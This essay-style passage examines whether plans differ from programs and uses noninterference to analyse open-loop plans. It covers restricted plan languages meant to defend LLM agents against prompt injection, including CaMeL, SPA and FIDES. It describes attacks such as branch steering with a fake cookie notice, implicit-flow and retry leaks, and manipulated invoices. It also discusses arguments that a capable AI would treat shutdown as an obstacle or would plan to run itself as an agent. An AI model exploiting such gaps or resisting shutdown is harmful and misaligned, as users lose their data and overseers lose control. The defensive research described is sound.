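Some planning researchers stopped treating plans and programs as different kinds of thing. Planning had meant generating a sequence of actions that would bring about a goal. In an invited talk in 1991, Drew McDermott of Yale argued that such a sequence is just a simple kind of program, and too simple to control a real robot. He said that all robots have programs, and defined a robot's plan as "that part of its program whose future execution it reasons about explicitly".

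On this definition, the same twenty lines of code can be a plan in a robot that reasons about them and just part of the program in a robot that doesn't. Code can be a plan whether or not it contains branches or loops. The refund program is a plan if the planner worked out what would happen when it ran.

McDermott (1992), in *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior*, built a system on this idea for a simulated robot with two hands. Its controller treats the current plan as a complete specification of how to behave, while the planner searches for a better one. For instance, the planner might detect that carrying three balls to two places will need more than two hands, and consider reordering the errands or fetching a box. It evaluates a plan by running it through the same interpreter the controller uses, except that the interpreter records a prediction instead of moving the robot. When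 the planner finds a plan it predicts will be better, it swaps that plan in while the robot is working.

An owner who had approved the robot's first plan would soon see it carry out a different one. At any moment the controller is only following a program, but the robot as a whole is searching and adapting while it acts. Determining which of the four abilities are present therefore requires examining both the plan and everything that can change it.

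*Acting and Planning Using Operational Models* (Patra, Ghallab and colleagues, 2019) brings planning and acting even closer together by using the same models for both. Planners traditionally use descriptive models, which describe an action's effects, such as "after this step, the robot has the tool". To act, a robot needs operational models, which specify how to perform the action, with loops and tests for when things go wrong. Using only operational models avoids the difficulty of keeping two sets consistent.

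In one example, several robots explore an area. One procedure for getting a tool checks the tools until it finds a free one, then sends the robot to drive there and take it. Another recharges the robot first. When the acting component reaches the step "get a tool", it calls the planner, which simulates the applicable procedures and returns the one that scores best. If that procedure fails when executed, the acting component calls the planner again and excludes the procedures it has already executed.

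The planner's scoring relies on this chance to try again. It maximises expected efficiency, which is 1 divided by the cost, and counts a failure as zero. Minimising expected cost instead would rule out any procedure that might fail, because a failed command has an infinite cost. Suppose one procedure always works and costs 10, while another costs 5 but works only 60% of the time. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the planner recommends the second. That may be sensible for fetching a tool, but it would be a poor choice if a failed attempt broke something, unless the cost model included the damage.

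The robot uses the same procedures for planning and acting, with the same branches, loops and subtasks. Patra and colleagues explain that commands are simulated during planning, while an execution platform performs them during acting. This is the best case for the claim that planning and acting have become the same, but the two still differ in whether anything moves, as shown in the last column of the table.

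Somebody also has to maintain the separation between testing a plan and acting on it. If a planner tests its refund program on what it treats as a copy of the shop's system, but the copy still has the real bank password, the test pays the customer real money.

### Is the danger in the search or in the feedback?

People who worry about very capable planners disagree about how much this distinction matters. One side thinks the danger lies in the search for effective plans, whatever form the plans take. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argued that a planner and an agent would differ much less in their internal workings than in their outward behavior. Karnofsky's imagined AI has to understand what the user wants, predict the world, find a good plan without checking every possibility, and explain that plan to the user. An agent also has to do the first three. Any of these can go wrong.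 Yudkowsky wrote that the instruction to make suggestions without doing anything is "just more English" until somebody turns it into mathematics.

He borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a person asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that the person will soon die and that nothing can be done, because it predicts that the person will respond by suicide, which removes the disease at no cost. The answer causes harm without containing a program, a sensor or even a list of steps, because the AI searches for whatever text leads to the specified result, with the reader as the effector.

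*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* extends the argument to plans that nobody has chosen or carried out yet. In it, Raemon retells a conversation with John Wentworth, who imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Wentworth expects most of the plans near the top to involve acquiring resources and power, usually in ways that are bad for people, because human values are complicated and few plans respect them. If he is right, asking an AI for a hundred plans and picking a nice one won't help much, because the reader would have to spot the bad ones and might find no good ones.

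Nobody has counted these plans, and the conclusion depends on how a planner searches. A language model that learned from human writing doesn't pick evenly from all the plans that would work. Richard Ngo made a broader objection in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with other goals, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure, but it is plainly wrong for chess, since people have built programs that beat grandmasters and harm nobody. Something about the harder goals must make the difference, and Ngo thought the post hadn't explained what.

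Several people replied that a chess program searches only chess moves, while a planner that also modeled the outside world might find that drugging the opponent works better. This is a good answer, but it changes the claim to one about strong search over a wide range of actions. On that account, limiting the actions a planner can consider could make a strong search safe.

The argument shows that a plan's form can't make it harmless, since a ten-step recipe for a poison contains no feedback and is still as dangerous as the person who follows it. But the argument leaves open whether form makes any difference, because it doesn't compare a plan that can react with one that can't when both came from equally good searches.

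One reason to care about feedback is that it affects how an AI responds when people resist it. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares proposes saying that an AI "wants" an outcome if it achieves that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about feelings. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. He argues that long, difficult tasks require this ability to adjust. An AI that has it will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

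Soares doesn't discuss fixed plans, but his account implies that a straight-line plan doesn't want anything. If someone changes the locks after step three, the plan still continues to step four and fails.

Some early evidence suggests that more adaptable AI agents are also more useful. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with those on SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks. The researchers call their results preliminary, and newer models tend to be better at most things, so two unrelated skills could also show a high correlation. If the link is real, people who want useful plans will keep asking for ones that can adapt.

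By Soares's test, the endgame table wants checkmate, because it gets there whatever the opponent plays. But it has no entry for the opponent reaching for the power switch, so it does nothing in response. A plan that responds to observations can resist a shutdown only if it has a response to the shutdown itself, either because the planner foresaw it or because something can work out a response during the run.

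Very simple code can counteract interference. Many servers run a small program that checks every few seconds whether another program is running and restarts it if it isn't. This checker has a loop and one test, and it does no search. Its author was probably thinking about crashes, but it also restarts a program that someone stopped on purpose, unless they stop the checker too. A reviewer who looks for planner calls but skips harmless-looking loops would miss it.

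A plan without feedback can't respond to people. A robot saw that runs on a timer won't restart itself after someone cuts the power, but it also won't stop when someone is standing in the way. A fixed plan is easier to correct because it can't work around an off switch outside the plan, but it still needs that switch.

Suppose a plan has to get past ten checkpoints, and at each one a defender uses one of two countermeasures, which call for different actions. A plan that branches on the observed countermeasure always gets through, while a fixed list of actions gets through only if the planner predicted all ten countermeasures correctly. If the planner predicts each one with probability q, independently, the list succeeds with probability q^10, which is about 0.1% when q is 0.5, 35% when it is 0.9 and 90% when it is 0.99.

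A good enough planner can therefore do without feedback, as the first side fears. A commenter on Raemon's post similarly argued that if God could predict the chess champion Magnus Carlsen perfectly, a beginner could beat Carlsen with half a page of moves written down before the game. But the defender can limit how good the predictions get by tossing a coin to choose each countermeasure after the planner has finished. Then no amount of intelligence raises q above 0.5, and the fixed list fails 1,023 times out of 1,024, while a plan that can observe the countermeasures still succeeds every time.

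A plan that cannot react is less dangerous than one that can when people have time to oppose it and do so unpredictably, for example by choosing a new random password. Being unable to react does not make a plan safer if it does its harm in the first step or if nobody notices it until it is over.

Another commenter on the same post doubted that very capable planners would produce fixed plans for hard goals, because the world is too chaotic to write out a full plan for, say, a programme of biology experiments. The planner would have to write out a branch for every possible result and work out how each result would change its theories. The plan "do some science and digest the actual results" is far shorter, but it needs a reasoner to carry it out. The commenter therefore expected one of four outcomes when people ask an AI for a plan to do something very hard: the AI finds no plan, runs out of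 time or memory, proposes a plan that runs a reasoner, or asks for live observations and gives out one action at a time. The first two are useless. In the third, people have to make sure that the reasoner is safe, and in the fourth, that the AI itself is safe, just as if they had built an agent.

This argument applies to hard goals, but it's unclear which goals are hard enough. One reader thought a short list of instructions might let a novice beat a strong chess player, while others replied that a novice would apply even perfect advice too slowly and with too many blunders. The commenter who described the four outcomes made an exception for curing cancer, which might take only an enormous amount of fast trial and error, so a plan for it could be a loop with no reasoner in it.

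## Restricting the plan language so that observations cannot change the actions

People who worry about how a plan might react to events could restrict the planner to a language in which plans can't react. They could then check the language once instead of looking for hidden reactions in every plan. That check requires an exact statement of what the language has to rule out, and computer security has had one since 1982.

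In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer (1982) defined noninterference for computers that several groups of people share. One group does not interfere with another if nothing it does can change what the other group sees. The definition can be applied to plans by treating everything that supplies observations as one group and the plan's actions as what the other group sees. A plan is open-loop exactly when the observations don't interfere with the actions.

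Write A(o) for the full list of actions, including their arguments, that a plan takes when the observations are o. The plan is open-loop if

A(o) = A(o′)

for every two possible sequences of observations o and o′. This is the definition from the first section, rewritten to compare two runs.

A weaker property stops only untrusted sources from changing the actions. If t is the observations from sources the owner trusts and u is all the others, the property requires that A(t, u) = A(t, u′). A plan can then react to the owner's calendar but not to a stranger's email.

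### Seven kinds of plan language

Plan languages differ in how much of a plan they let an observation change:

| Plan language | What an observation can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| literal sequence | nothing | water for twenty minutes every morning |
| sequence that may stop | where the plan ends | the same, but stop if an alarm sounds |
| data passing without branches | the arguments of fixed steps | email today's soil reading to the owner |
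| bounded tree | which of the written steps run | skip the morning if the soil is wet |
| loop over a returned list | how often the written steps run, and on what | water every zone on a list of dry zones |
| general code | anything a program can compute from the observations | water until the soil is wet |
| code that can run new code | also which program runs | fetch a script from a server and run it |

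Only the literal sequence is sure to be open-loop. A loop over a returned list always ends if the list is finite, whereas general code may run forever. The last two rows are equally powerful in principle, because general code can include an interpreter, a program that reads and carries out instructions. But a ready-made command for running new code lets even a one-line plan run code that no reviewer has read.

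The table ranks languages by how much of the plan's structure can change, not by how much information gets through. Ten yes-or-no tests let through at most ten bits. A 1,000-character email can contain thousands of bits, so a plan that only passes data along may behave in far more ways than a tree. If the data is passed as an operating system command, the plan belongs in the last row.

### A plan without "if" can still branch

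The good policy in the tiger problem was to listen twice, open a door if the two growls agreed, and otherwise listen again. It can be written without an "if":

```python
first = listen()      # "left" or "right"
second = listen()
table = {
    ("left", "left"): "open right",
    ("right", "right"): "open left",
    ("left", "right"): "listen",
    ("right", "left"): "listen",
}
do(table[first, second])
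```

This program has no tests or loops, so it runs the same lines in the same order every time. It is still closed-loop and worth 2.72 on average, because it uses the two readings to look up the third action in the table.

Arithmetic can also act as an "if". Python counts `True` as 1 and `False` as 0, so `water(minutes=20 * soil_is_dry())` waters for twenty minutes if the soil is dry and for zero minutes if it isn't. A loop over a list of dry zones also acts as an "if", because it does nothing when the list is empty.

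A designer could ban tables, arithmetic and loops, but that would still leave `water(minutes=suggested_minutes())`, which sends a value straight from a tool to the valve. So it isn't enough to look for forbidden words. The plan may read the sensor as often as it likes, but the checker has to make sure that nothing it reads affects an action. (Even then, a tool could read a sensor of its own, like the clock-based controller with a moisture sensor attached.)

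### Loop counts, errors, stopping and timing

An observation can affect an action without supplying any of its arguments. Suppose a program prints the same reminder once for each person the staff database lists on the sales team. The text never changes, but the number of copies depends on the database.

Errors can also let observations change a plan's actions. A program that divides by a sensor reading crashes if the reading is zero, so whether its later steps run depends on the reading, even if they don't mention it. If the program catches the error and does something else, the error works like an "if" statement. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists control flow through errors among the features that make Python plans hard to analyse, and recommends writing plans in a language designed for security instead.

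Many proofs of noninterference are "termination-insensitive", which means, roughly, that they compare only runs that finish. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves termination-insensitive noninterference for a small language in which agents can call language models and run the code they get back. By this standard, a plan that can react to observations only by stopping counts as noninterfering, although it is closed-loop under the strict definition. This weaker standard may be good enough if somebody has checked the state the plan leaves behind at each point where it can stop. But if the owner keeps restarting the plan until it finishes, the owner and the plan together form a loop.

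Timing can depend on observations even when the actions don't. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that may send only the exact reply its owner has approved, and may send it only once. A malicious email tells the assistant to send private data instead. If the data differs from the approved reply, a monitor blocks the attempt and the reply goes out on schedule. If the two are identical, the monitor allows the attempt, and the same message goes out one step early. Someone who can time the message can therefore learn whether the private data matches the reply, even though the message is the same in both cases.

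Timing counts only if A(o) records when each action happens. In that case, reading a slow sensor before a fixed action can make the plan closed-loop, because the sensor's delay varies and changes when the action happens. Scheduling each action for a fixed clock time avoids this, as long as the sensor returns its reading before then.

### Why no checker can be right about every program

Take any program P that only calculates, without sensing or acting, and put it in front of a short sprinkler plan:

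```python
P()
if soil_is_dry():
    water(minutes=20)
```

The plan is closed-loop if P finishes and open-loop if P runs forever, because then it never waters, whatever the observations are. A checker that classified every plan correctly could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

If a plan has a limited number of steps and each reading has finitely many possible values, a checker can find out whether the readings can change the actions by trying every possible sequence of them. That takes about a million trial runs for twenty yes-or-no readings and about a trillion for forty.

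A practical checker looks for a simple proof that the plan is open-loop, and rejects the plan if it doesn't find one. It will reject some open-loop plans, but if its rules are sound, it will accept only open-loop plans. The planner can often rewrite a rejected plan in a form that passes.

### Checking a plan step by step

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an agent whose planner writes a complete plan in a small language before any tool runs. The language has six kinds of step:

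- **Retrieve** loads a value saved from an earlier request.
- **Tool** calls an outside tool, and is the only step that can change anything outside the agent.
- **Quarantined model call** gives text to a language model that has no tools and must answer in a set format.
- **Display** shows something to the user.
- **Condition** compares values and runs one of two branches.
- **Loop** runs the same steps for each item in a list.

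A step's inputs can only be constants, earlier values or combinations of these, without arithmetic or functions. That rules out the multiplication trick, but a plan could still query the quarantined model for which door to open after two growls. To catch this, SPA labels each value with how secret and how trustworthy it is, and traces the labels through the plan before running it.

The same method can check for open-loop behaviour with just two labels. "Fixed" means that the value was settled before the run, and "observed" means that it wasn't. The rules are:

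- Constants are fixed.
- A tool call may depend only on fixed values, including those in any condition or loop around it. Whatever it returns is observed.
- A model call may read observed values, since it can't affect anything outside the program. Its answer is observed.
- Everything inside a condition depends on the values that the condition compares, and everything inside a loop depends on the list.

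SPA gives a model's answer the same label as the text the model read. An open-loop check has to be stricter, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

Here is a short plan to check:

```python
reading = soil_sensor()                           # 1
water(minutes=20)                                 # 2
note = ask_model("Describe this reading", reading)  # 3
if reading == "dry":                              # 4
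    water(minutes=10)                             # 5
else:
    water(minutes=10)                             # 6
```

| Line | What it depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | accepted; `reading` is observed |
| 2 | a constant | accepted |
| 3 | `reading` | accepted; `note` is observed |
| 4 | `reading` | both branches now depend on `reading` |
| 5 | a constant and `reading` | rejected |

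The checker stops at line 5 and rejects the whole plan. This is a false alarm, because the sprinkler runs for thirty minutes in total whatever the sensor reports. If the planner replaces lines 4 to 6 with a single `water(minutes=10)`, the plan passes. If the planner then adds a line that emails `note` to the owner, the checker rightly rejects the plan again, because the email's text would depend on the soil.

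The check doesn't cover early stopping. SPA ends the run if a tool fails or returns a value in the wrong format. If the sensor does either at line 1, the lawn gets no water, even under the corrected plan. Moving both watering steps before the sensor reading solves this, because the sensor can no longer affect them.

That suggests letting the program act until its first observation and then blocking all further actions, a simple rule that works for any code. Before that observation, the program has only its fixed inputs, so its actions can't vary. But the rule is very restrictive, because even a message confirming that the first action worked is an observation. The program would have to do without such messages or stop acting once it received one.

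In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) considered noninterference for protecting secrets and rejected it for much the same reason. It would, in effect, stop an agent from doing anything outsiders can see once the agent might have read something secret. They chose a weaker property, explicit secrecy, instead. It blocks secret values from going directly into a visible action, but it does not stop someone from inferring secrets from which actions the agent takes.

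### Agents that must read text they can't trust

These restricted languages are meant to guard against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page and a language model follows them as if they came from the user. Making agents open-loop is not the goal, so the languages block feedback from some sources and allow it from others.

Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything prevents an injected instruction from adding a step, but doesn't protect the data that passes between steps. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of a plan to find a company report online, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can't make the agent email anyone else, but can put a phishing message into the summary.

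*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which adds protection for the data. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the system, a privileged language model writes the plan from the user's request, and a quarantined model with no tools processes the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. For example, a policy might block sending a private file to an address that came from a web page.

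The plans are programs in a restricted form of Python that allows branches. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that data from tools may affect which of a plan's branches runs but can't add new ones, a property called control-flow integrity. A plan with this property can still be closed-loop, so a stranger's email can still determine which of the planned actions the agent takes.

Dongol shows that a branch can leak private information even when the values sent are harmless. In one example, the plan queries the quarantined model, then sends an outsider the number 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are constants from the plan, so a check on the values finds nothing wrong. But the answer can depend on the user's private notes, in which case the outsider learns something about them. The example represents CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, meant to close this gap by labelling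 values with the conditions that control them, but Dongol leaves that mode for future work.

Tracking values only while the program runs creates another gap, which Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. The trick dates from the 1970s. A sprinkler version looks like this:

```python
skip = True
go = True
if soil_is_dry():
    skip = False
if skip:
    go = False
if go:
    water(minutes=20)
```

Suppose the monitor marks a variable whenever the program changes it under a condition that depends on an observation.

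- **If the soil is dry**, the program sets `skip` to false, and the monitor marks it. The second condition is false, so the program never touches `go`, which stays true and unmarked. The sprinkler runs.
- **If the soil is wet**, the program doesn't change `skip`, so it stays true and unmarked. The second condition then looks harmless. The program sets `go` to false, again without a mark, and the sprinkler stays off.

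Either way, the final test depends on an unmarked variable, even though the soil determines the result. The monitor misses this dependence because it can't mark a variable in a line that never runs. A checker that reads both branches before the plan runs would mark `skip` and `go` in either case. SPA's language prevents the trick because a plan can't reassign a variable.

Garby and colleagues found a further leak outside the part of CaMeL that tracks values. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it. An attacker who can keep the loop retrying could learn the whole secret this way.

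### A plan language with machine-checked proofs

Dongol's PlanTERS is a plan language designed for machine-checked proofs about agents. It has six commands: read a trusted source, read an untrusted source, call a tool, calculate a value, jump to one of two places in the plan, and clear the model's memory of what it has read. Jumping backwards makes a loop, so plans can be general code. The language restricts very little, and a separate monitor provides the protection by allowing or denying each tool call and each untrusted read.

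Like Costa and colleagues, Dongol considers noninterference too strong for a useful agent. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests with its owner's availability is supposed to reveal the calendar to whoever asks. Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys injected instructions. An agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to tell two secrets apart, the attacker could also tell them apart with the reference agent.

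He proves that one simple monitor is enough for every plan in the language. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could call. This resembles the rule of acting first and sensing later, except that trusted readings don't trigger the removal and harmless tools stay available. The proof assumes that each injected instruction makes a single call, and that no secret affects when the model obeys.

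The paper's verdicts on 25 example agents concern leaks of the user's data. Dongol explicitly leaves out injections that make an agent act without leaking anything, so an agent can be relatively secure and still let a stranger decide what it does. The proofs also don't measure usefulness, since, as Dongol points out, a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure.

### What the restrictions cost

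AgentDojo, a benchmark that several of these groups used, has 97 office-style tasks in four simulated settings: email and calendars, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. It also plants malicious instructions in the data the agent reads.

Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much they depend on what the agent finds. Their percentages work out as follows:

| What the task needs | Tasks |
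|---|---|
| only passing data from one tool to another | 26 |
| also a model that reads the data, for example to summarise it | 51 |
| different tool calls for different data | 20 |

So a planner could fix the sequence of tools in advance for about four-fifths of the tasks. These plans still aren't strictly open-loop. For example, if the task is to send the latest three emails to someone on Slack, the content of the message depends on the emails.

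The researchers tested a planner that could pass data along without reading it. It saw a label such as `#read_emails_0` where the text would have been, and could give that label to the next tool. They compared it with a basic agent and with their own system, FIDES, in which a quarantined model can also answer questions about hidden text. All three used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. These are averages over the four settings:

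| Planner | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with policy checks | Successful attacks without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic agent | 84.3% | 41.9% | 152 |
| data passing only | 46.5% | 45.9% | 0 |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% | 21 |

With the policy checks on, no attack succeeded against any of them. Without checks, hiding the data stopped every attack but lowered task success by 38 percentage points. Some of the drop happened because the model made mistakes, such as mixing up the names of hidden values. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed more tasks.

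The figures still understate how much removing feedback hurts performance, because only the fields that an attacker could have written in were hidden from the planner. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if there is a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions from the planner but showed it the amounts and dates. The planner judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because it blocked feedback from the descriptions but not from the amounts.

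FIDES can also let the planner see a quarantined model's answer if the answer is just yes or no. Costa and colleagues argue that one bit is too little to contain a malicious instruction. That seems right, but one bit is enough to determine which of two actions the planner takes.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on the same 97 tasks with a small recent model, GPT-5.4 nano, and ran it with and without the label check:

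| SPA | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| without the label check | 53.0% | 4 of 949 |
| with the label check | 29.0% | 0 of 949 |

The check rejected about 53% of runs before any tool was called, mostly because a plan gave untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. Many ordinary requests, such as paying the amount on an invoice, need to do this. SPA applies one standard to all of a tool's arguments, whereas Costa and colleagues' approach can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message. Girrens and Wang suggest setting a separate standard for each argument to recover some of the rejected tasks.

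The check stopped four attacks but nearly halved the number of tasks completed, which looks like a poor trade-off on this benchmark. However, the benchmark's attacks mostly consist of instructions for the agent to follow, and SPA's planner never sees them. An attacker who changed the account number on an invoice would get past a fixed plan, and this benchmark provides little evidence of how often that would work.

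Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. In an independent run for *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the system the paper proposes. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Their own agent, with its checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The loss in performance therefore depends heavily on how the policies are written, and not just on whether the system tracks data.

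*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a step that checks CaMeL's plans before they run. It could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies in advance. The interpreter still has to enforce the other six because they depend on information that exists only during the run. On 22 of the 97 tasks, both CaMeL and CaMeLoT failed because the plan itself didn't do what the user had asked, not because of the checks.

### Forty branches for one task on a screen

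An agent that operates a computer through its screen needs much more feedback than one that calls tools, because it has to find each button before clicking it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to write complete plans for such tasks anyway. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to predict what might appear and write a branch for each possibility, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. While the plan runs, quarantined models look at the screen, answer yes-or-no questions about it and return the positions of buttons.

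The plans grew accordingly:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| branches | 4 | 40 |

About half of each computer-use plan is made up of fallbacks that don't run on a given occasion. Leaving loops aside, forty tests allow 41 paths if they are nested, or about a trillion if they come one after another. A reviewer would struggle to check a 213-line plan like this for every task, even though the planner wrote all of it in advance.

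On OSWorld, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models working in the usual way, where they look at the screen before every step. It improved the results of some small open models by up to 19%. A task counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, which assumes that somebody can tell which attempt was right.

Attackers can also exploit the branches. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step to find and close cookie notices, so the quarantined model returned the position of the fake one, and the agent clicked on it and opened the attacker's website. The agent took only steps that were in the original plan. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering", and they designed attacks against two defences: comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, and asking a second model to confirm the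 first one's answer.

CaMeL's usual remedy, a policy on each tool's arguments, is hard to apply to clicks. A policy can block an email to an unknown address, but a click's only argument is its position on the screen. A click at the same position could log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious page, depending on what the screen shows.

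## Feedback that returns through the actions or through repeated planning

Before going away in January, a homeowner sets the heating to hold the room at 20 degrees. This plan is a literal sequence with one action and one constant, so it would pass any check for noninterference. But the boiler might run for two hours on a mild day and nine on a frosty one, because a thermostat measures the room's temperature and switches the boiler on and off.

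A checker can prove that no observation changes what a plan passes to its actions. But feedback can still return inside the actions, through what they leave behind, or when someone runs the planner again.

### One step for the plan, many for the thermostat

If the thermostat checks the room once a minute, it sends the boiler 1,440 on-or-off signals a day, each based on a reading. The plan has only one instruction, "hold the room at 20 degrees". The system is open-loop if that instruction counts as a single action, and closed-loop if each signal counts as an action. Whether a plan is open-loop therefore depends on what counts as an action.

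Robot plans have several such levels. In Patra and colleagues' exploration example, "explore zone 1, then explore zone 2" would be a fixed list of two tasks, but each task is a procedure with its own tests, such as whether the robot has arrived and whether its data store is full. The lowest level consists of commands, which are themselves programs. The software above them receives only a signal that a command is still running, has failed or has succeeded.

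An action may also contain feedback at lower levels. For example, a motor that turns a wheel to a set angle often measures the angle and corrects it. A rule against feedback at every level would ban a lot of ordinary machinery. It is more practical to list what each permitted action can measure, what it can change and when it ends. The thermostat measures one temperature and controls one boiler. "Keep the customers happy" is also a single step with no variable arguments, but whoever carries it out might read anything and do almost anything.

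You can often guess from an action's wording whether it needs feedback. "Run the boiler for two hours" describes an operation, which a timer can carry out. "Hold the room at 20 degrees" describes a result, and when the weather is unpredictable, achieving it requires measuring the room's temperature.

### Steps that leave something running

Here is another plan without a test or a loop:

1. Save the attached script on the garden computer.
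2. Schedule it to run every morning at six.

The plan finishes in a second, but the script then reads the soil sensor every morning and waters the lawn if the soil is dry, for as long as the computer runs. A plan to hire a gardener "to keep the lawn green" has the same effect. It ends once the gardener accepts, but the gardener will look at the lawn every week and decide what it needs.

Noninterference holds in both cases because it covers only the plan's own actions. The planner wasn't allowed to write a loop in the plan, so it put one into an argument. A limit on the form of plans must therefore also cover the list of permitted actions and any argument that is itself a set of instructions.

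Code can contain a conditional plan, but so can an email to an assistant, such as "If the pipe has frozen, call a plumber; otherwise open the valve." A prompt for a language model can contain one too, as can an entry in a task list that another program reads every night. If a plan can send free text to a person or program that will act on it, restricting the plan's own language achieves little.

Numbers and choices from a short list are safer, but they can still change a loop that is already running. For example, a plan that raises the thermostat from 20 degrees to 35 starts no new process, but the existing heating loop will overheat the house. A reviewer should compare the running processes and their settings before and after the plan.

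*Tools want to become agents* considers a tool AI that is asked for the best plan within its controller's resources, such as energy, money and social power. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else the controller has. The best plan might therefore have a single step: run this AI as an agent, as a continuing process, and give it the goal. Despite the title, the argument only requires the tool to rank plans by how well they work, not to want anything.

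Removing "run the AI" from the permitted actions blocks this plan, but not a plan to hire a programmer to set up the agent. Drexler accepts a version of the problem. He writes that a full range of AI services would include a service for building agents, and that without constraints people could use it to build dangerous ones.

### Planning again from wherever things stand

Feedback can also return when every action is simple and leaves nothing running. It is enough to run the planner again. Engineers do this deliberately in receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, which chemical plants and oil refineries have used since the 1980s:

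1. Measure the current state.
2. Plan the next N actions.
3. Carry out the first m of them.
4. Go back to step 1.

In *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizon*, Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2012) call N the prediction horizon and m the control horizon. The system "stays in open–loop for m steps" in each round, but they still call the whole procedure a feedback law because each action depends on the state at the last measurement and the number of steps since then.

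Suppose a barge has to stay on the centre line of a canal. Every minute, the wind pushes it one metre to the left or right with equal probability. Write x for its distance to the right of the line in metres, u for the steering correction and w for the wind:

x_(t+1) = x_t + u_t + w_t

The planner can't predict the wind, so it plans as if there were none. With N = 4, its plan from position x is always −x, 0, 0, 0, which means steering back to the line at once and then going straight. The table shows eight minutes under the same wind, first with m = N = 4 and then with m = 1.

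| Minute | Wind | Correction, m = 4 | Position, m = 4 | Correction, m = 1 | Position, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | +1 | −2 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| 6 | +1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | +1 | 0 | 2 | +1 | 1 |

With m = 1, the barge is never more than a metre from the line. The system follows the rule "steer back by however far off you are", but none of the eight plans contains that rule. Each plan is a list of four numbers that would pass the strictest check.

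If the trip lasts four minutes and the planner runs once, m = N gives an open-loop system with one possible sequence of corrections. Over eight minutes, m = 4 allows five sequences, because the barge can be in five places when the planner runs again, while m = 1 allows 128. So m = N is open-loop only if the planner runs once. If the planner runs repeatedly, the system is also closed-loop, but slower to respond. If the planner ran only once for a 100-minute trip, the barge would typically end up about ten metres from the line.

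Engineers sometimes choose a larger m to save computing time. *Numerical experiments with multistep model-predictive control approaches and sensitivity updates* (2018), a paper about steering cars, points out that carrying out m actions per round divides the number of planning problems by m. In one variant, the controller also replans within a round, but it needs to only when the measured state differs from the predicted one.

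Replanning more often doesn't always give better guarantees. Grüne and colleagues study systems with no disturbances, where the planner has an exact model. Suppose that from any state, the lowest possible total penalty over any number of steps is at most ten times the lowest possible penalty for a single step. By their formulas, a planner that carries out one action before replanning is guaranteed to bring the system to its target if it looks 23 steps ahead. A planner that carries out half of each plan before replanning has the same guarantee if it looks only 14 steps ahead.

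With an exact model, every new measurement matches the planner's prediction, so running longer in open loop does no harm. Real models are less accurate, and *Reducing the Prediction Horizon in NMPC* (2011) warns that staying in open loop for more than one sampling period may cause severe robustness problems. Its algorithm therefore checks during the run whether the system can return to feedback sooner without losing the guarantee.

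### A person who approves every round

Now suppose a person has to approve each of the barge's plans. The system is still closed-loop, because each plan depends on where the barge is. But the person can stop the barge at every round, and only has to read four numbers to see what it will do next.

With m = 1, that means 43,200 plans in a 30-day month, and few people would read them all. Planning once an hour reduces that to 720, but the barge will typically have drifted almost eight metres by the end of each hour.

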